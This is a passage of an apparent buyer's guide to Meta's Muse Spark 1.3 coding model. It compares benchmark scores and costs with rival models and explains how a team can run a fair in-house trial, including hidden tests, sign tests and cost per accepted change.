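DataCamp, which teaches data and programming skills online, ran Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 once each on three coding tasks. Version 1.3 cost less on two of the tasks and needed fewer completions (separate responses from the model) on both. It cost 38% more on the third, which made it 12% more expensive overall.

The third task made 1.3 more expensive overall. If the two models had cost the same on that task, 1.3 would have been cheaper in total. The task must have made up at least 32% of 1.2's bill, because a 38% rise on a smaller share could not have added 12% to the total. Whether 1.3 is cheaper for a particular team would therefore depend heavily on its mix of work.

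With one run per task, the test can't separate a difference between the models from ordinary variation between runs of the same model. The agent may have made a mistake on the third task that it would avoid on another run. Even if neither model were cheaper in general, 1.3 would still be cheaper on at least two of the three tasks half the time. The test is a useful warning that Meta's 25% saving in tokens may not appear on every job, but it can't show which model is cheaper overall.

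### Other hands-on tests

On launch day, Willison asked 1.3 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. In a Hacker News thread, he reported that the drawing took 38 seconds, cost 4.2 cents and had a better bicycle frame and wing than 1.2's. Another commenter noted that 1.3 had used three times as many tokens as 1.2. The test requires only one response and no tools, so it is weak evidence about agent work.

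MindStudio, which sells its own AI products, asked several models to clone an action game. Muse Spark 1.3 produced a bare cube shooting other cubes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 made playable games with finished graphics. This was one request, and it tested visual design as much as programming.

Most first-hand accounts of Muse Spark outside Muse Code concern version 1.2, and they conflict. Kira quotes a developer who said it got stuck searching files in OpenCode and couldn't finish a simple task. In the launch-day thread, another OpenCode user called it the best free model there for simple or moderate tasks with precise instructions. A third developer, who was rebuilding an old game from its compiled program, found 1.2 good and fast but said it could make repeated attempts at a bug without progress. He then switched to GLM-5.3-Flash, which he found better at identifying the likely cause.

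### Muse Spark 1.3 in Cursor

The best public evidence about Muse Spark 1.3 outside Muse Code comes from Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Cursor's test, CursorBench, consists of ambiguous tasks from real sessions, including bug finding, refactoring and code review, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* explains that Cursor built the test because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. One task is just an error trace followed by the word "fix".

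Cursor ran 1.3 at all six reasoning levels. These are some of the results as of 1 December:

| Model and reasoning level | Score | Cost per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 21.3% | $0.69 | 42 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, medium | 31.3% | $1.75 | 77 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 32.1% | $1.97 | 85 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | 34.6% | $2.33 | 96 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 41.9% | $2.89 | 113 |
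| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, xhigh | 45.2% | $0.56 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 50.0% | $2.85 | 52 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | 41 |

Muse Spark 1.3 scores similarly to Sol, its rival in September, at well under half the cost. But newer models have overtaken both. Haiku 5.5 at xhigh scored higher than Muse Spark 1.3 at max, at a fifth of the cost. Opus 5.5 at medium cost about the same as Muse Spark 1.3 at max, scored eight points higher and took less than half as many steps.

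Cursor's documentation gives "high" as the default reasoning level for 1.3, and at that level the model scored almost ten points below its best. Moving from medium to high raised the score by less than a point, which may be chance, and added 22 cents to the cost. Moving from xhigh to max raised it by seven points and added 56 cents. Cursor also limits the context window to 300,000 tokens unless the developer turns on Max Mode, which is separate from the max reasoning level.

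More than 90% of the $2.89 cost per task at max must have been for input that Cursor's token count leaves out. Cursor counted 56,572 tokens per task, which would cost $0.24 even if they were all output. Much of the uncounted input was probably the agent rereading its own history, since each task took 113 steps.

Cursor's table doesn't include Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Wonder or any of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. A team that wants to compare 1.3 with those models on coding work like its own will have to run a trial.

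### Choosing the tasks

The best tasks for a trial are past changes that the team has accepted. The team could choose 20 from the last six months, with each type of work in roughly its usual proportion. It should choose them before running any model, or it may favour tasks that its current model does well.

For each task, the developer makes a copy of the repository at the commit just before the accepted change. The copy must not contain later history, because an agent that searches Git could find the answer there. The agent should also have no network access to the original repository.

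The developer keeps the tests that came with the accepted change out of the agent's copy of the code until the run is over. The developer should first confirm that these tests fail on the old code and pass on the accepted version. Some tests may be too strict. For example, a test that calls a new function by name will fail on a good fix that uses another name, so a person should look at any failure that seems odd.

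The test should use the request exactly as a colleague originally typed it, even if it was only an error message and "fix". A carefully rewritten request would test the model on better instructions than it will normally get. Because Meta trained 1.3 to ask questions, the developer should also prepare answers to the likely ones and give every model the same answers.

A run counts as a success if the hidden tests pass and a reviewer would accept the change. The reviewer shouldn't know which model wrote it. For every run, the team also records:

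- the cost, including any subagents
- the time from the request to the finished change
- how often a person had to correct the agent or answer a question
- any edits that nobody asked for

Unwanted edits should be counted separately because tests often miss them. An agent could repair the supplier import, pass every test and also reformat thirty unrelated files, which a colleague would then have to read.

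### Changing one thing at a time

In Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Muse Code*, Muse Code scores 61 on an index of coding agents and Cursor's command-line agent scores 46. But Muse Code ran Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh reasoning, while Cursor's agent ran GPT-5.5 at medium, so one can't tell from the scores whether the model, the harness or the reasoning level caused the gap.

Meta's August charts had the same problem. Kira points out that the gain was 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench but only 2.3 on Meta's internal coding benchmark, for which Meta named no harness. The two benchmarks also differ, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

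To compare 1.3 with Muse Wonder, the shop should run both in the same version of Muse Code, on the same computer, with the same `AGENTS.md` and permissions. If it also wants to know how 1.3 does in OpenCode, it should run 1.3 there as a second comparison.

Reasoning levels are harder to match because the names don't mean the same thing for every model. On CursorBench, Haiku 5.5 at max used about 345,000 tokens per task, six times as many as Muse Spark 1.3 at max. A comparison between models from different companies is fairer at levels that cost about the same or take about the same time.

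Every run should start from a fresh copy of the repository, since leftover files could help or hinder the next agent. The team should also alternate between the models. If it ran 1.3 on Monday and Wonder on Tuesday, a slow day on Meta's servers would affect only one of them.

Running each model three times on each task would show how much the results vary. For two models and 20 tasks, that is 120 runs. If Muse Spark 1.3 cost $1.00 a run and Wonder $3.12, the tokens would cost about $247, probably much less than the time spent reviewing the results.

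### How many wins are enough

Suppose 1.3 and a new model each attempt the same 20 tasks once. On 12 tasks, both succeed or both fail, so those tasks don't help decide which model is better. Of the other eight, the new model alone succeeds on seven and 1.3 alone succeeds on one.

A sign test measures how surprising it would be for the new model to win seven of the eight tasks if the models were equally good. The tasks would then be like eight coin tosses, which have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. The new model wins exactly seven tasks in eight of those outcomes and all eight in one, so its chance of winning at least seven is 9/256. A two-sided test also counts the outcomes in which the old model wins at least seven, which doubles the chance to 18/256, or about 0.07. If the new model won all eight, the result would be 2/256, or about 0.008.

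The figure of 0.07 is a p-value, which means that two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided about 7% of the time. It is not the probability that the models are equally good.

Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05. Seven wins out of eight doesn't meet that threshold, even though the gap is large (if the old model solved 11 of the 20 tasks, the new one solved 17). A trial of this size can easily miss smaller differences, such as the one or two points that separate leading models on many benchmarks. If the models differ on fewer than six tasks, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even when one model wins all of them, since five wins out of five gives about 0.06.

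The same test works for costs. DataCamp found 1.3 cheaper on two of three tasks, which gives a p-value of 1 and therefore no evidence in either direction.

If the team runs each model three times on every task, it should compare how often each model succeeds on a task but still count that task once. Three failures on the supplier import may all come from one misunderstanding, so 60 runs that repeat tasks are less informative than runs on 60 different tasks.

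A business decision doesn't always need a p-value below 0.05. If switching only means changing the model name and costs no more, seven wins out of eight is a good reason to switch. If it means rebuilding a harness, running another 20 tasks first would be worthwhile. The team should decide how many tasks to add beforehand, because adding them until the result looks convincing makes a fluke more likely. Testing many models has the same effect. With five comparisons between equally good models, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck could be as high as 23%.

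### Cost per accepted change

The price of a run leaves out the runs that fail and the time people spend reviewing. A better measure is:

(cost of all runs + cost of all review time) ÷ number of accepted changes

Suppose 1.3 succeeds on 12 of the 20 tasks at $1.00 a run, and Wonder succeeds on 15 at $3.12. A developer whose time costs $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt. For 1.3, the runs cost $20 and the reviews $300, for a total of $320, or $26.67 per accepted change. For Wonder, the total is $362.40, but that is only $24.16 per accepted change, even though its tokens cost three times as much.

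Good automatic tests could reverse that. If they reject every failed attempt, the developer reviews only the successes, and the cost falls to $16.67 for 1.3 and $19.16 for Wonder.

But a developer still has to do the tasks that the agent failed. If each of those takes an hour, finishing all 20 tasks costs $680 with 1.3 and about $587 with Wonder. A team that has to finish every task should compare these totals, while a team that can postpone the failed ones may prefer to compare the cost per accepted change.

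### The choice in December 2026

At the full price, Muse Spark 1.3 is no longer the obvious choice for new coding work. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the first alternative to test because it costs less and scores higher on CursorBench. A team that needs better results could try Gemini 4 Neon or Opus 5.5 for about what 1.3 costs at max. Muse Spark still makes sense for a team whose prompts and harness already work well with it, at least until a trial shows that switching is worthwhile.

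The contributor tier is a stronger argument for 1.3, provided the code can be shared with Meta. Every kind of token is at least 12.5 times cheaper there, so the CursorBench tasks would have cost at most about $0.23 each at max. Haiku scored 37.5% at $0.31 a task and 34.2% at $0.17, both below 1.3's 41.9%. For an open-source project with little money, 1.3 may still be the best value.

Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October, works in both Muse Code and the API, so it is the natural upgrade for existing customers. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it at $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. The hour-long session that cost $1.00 with 1.3 would cost $3.12 with Wonder. Cached input costs a third more than with 1.3, so the price gap is smaller in long sessions where most of the input is cached history.

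Meta built the Wonder models on larger base models and trained them on long-running coding projects. It also compared Wonder Full, the stronger version, with 1.3 on tasks that its later training hadn't targeted. Wonder Full did better on these than one would expect from its score on familiar tasks, judging by how 1.3 did on both. A private repository with its own conventions is probably more like the unfamiliar tasks, so ordinary benchmarks may understate what a customer gains from upgrading. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, which is another reason to run a trial.

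Willison reports that Artificial Analysis, an evaluator outside Meta, rates Wonder at its max setting as level with GPT-6.1 Sol. But Wonder trailed Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench in Meta's own results, 50.0 to 70.5, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an AI-written French news report.

Amplifying notes that Wonder Full is available only in Muse Code, on the Power and Maximum subscriptions. Le Fil IA lists these at $50 and $200 a month. Meta reports that the model scores 79.0 on DeepSWE, almost five points above Opus 5.5. It suits a developer who works in the terminal all day, and a month of the Power plan is an inexpensive way to try it. Wonder Full can't run the shop's refund agent because Meta doesn't offer the model through the API.

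Muse Spark Open is for customers who can't send their code to Meta or who want to retrain the model themselves. It is based on 1.2, so it lacks September's improvements. Meta runs it on two Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips and 512 GB of memory each. The model's 816 billion parameters fit in the combined 1,024 GB at one byte each, but not at two.

The speed depends on how fast the computers can read the 42 billion parameters active for each token. At one byte each, that is 42 GB per token, and the chip reads 1.2 TB a second. If the two computers take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, compared with the 73 that OpenRouter measured for Muse Spark 1.3. That may be fine for an overnight job but slow for a developer who is waiting. Meta tested this arrangement with Muse Code by fixing bugs and adding features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network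 Mastodon. The licence limits some commercial use, so a company should read it before buying the computers.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with a permissive licence, is an option for smaller jobs on a laptop. Willison used a version of about 18 GB to explore a codebase and explain how logging in works. He recommends models of this size for machines with at least 32 GB of memory. Muse Ember, which Meta designed for routine agent work such as coding subtasks and extracting information, is worth testing when price is the main concern.

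### How long 1.3 will stay available

Meta doesn't appear to have announced an end date for Muse Spark 1.3. Enterprise DNA's model directory listed it as available on 25 November, with no retirement date, and listed the contributor version the same way on 21 November. Meta has also kept older versions running. Version 1.1 was still on sale in October, after two successors had been released, and Enterprise DNA still listed 1.2 in late November.

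Since 11 November, Google's Vertex AI cloud service has also offered 1.3 through OpenRouter at the same standard prices, so OpenRouter's customers may still be able to use the model during an outage on Meta's servers.

Use of 1.3 through OpenRouter has fallen sharply, which may give Meta less reason to keep the model. Customers there sent it about 92 billion tokens on 12 October, the day Meta released Wonder, 15 billion two days later, and 9 billion on 25 November. These numbers exclude Muse Code and customers who go directly to Meta, and daily use also varied widely before October.

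A company that builds on 1.3 can have its program check Meta's list of available models daily and alert someone if `muse-spark-1.3` disappears. It should also keep its 20 trial tasks, with their hidden tests and prepared answers, so it can test a replacement before it has to switch.
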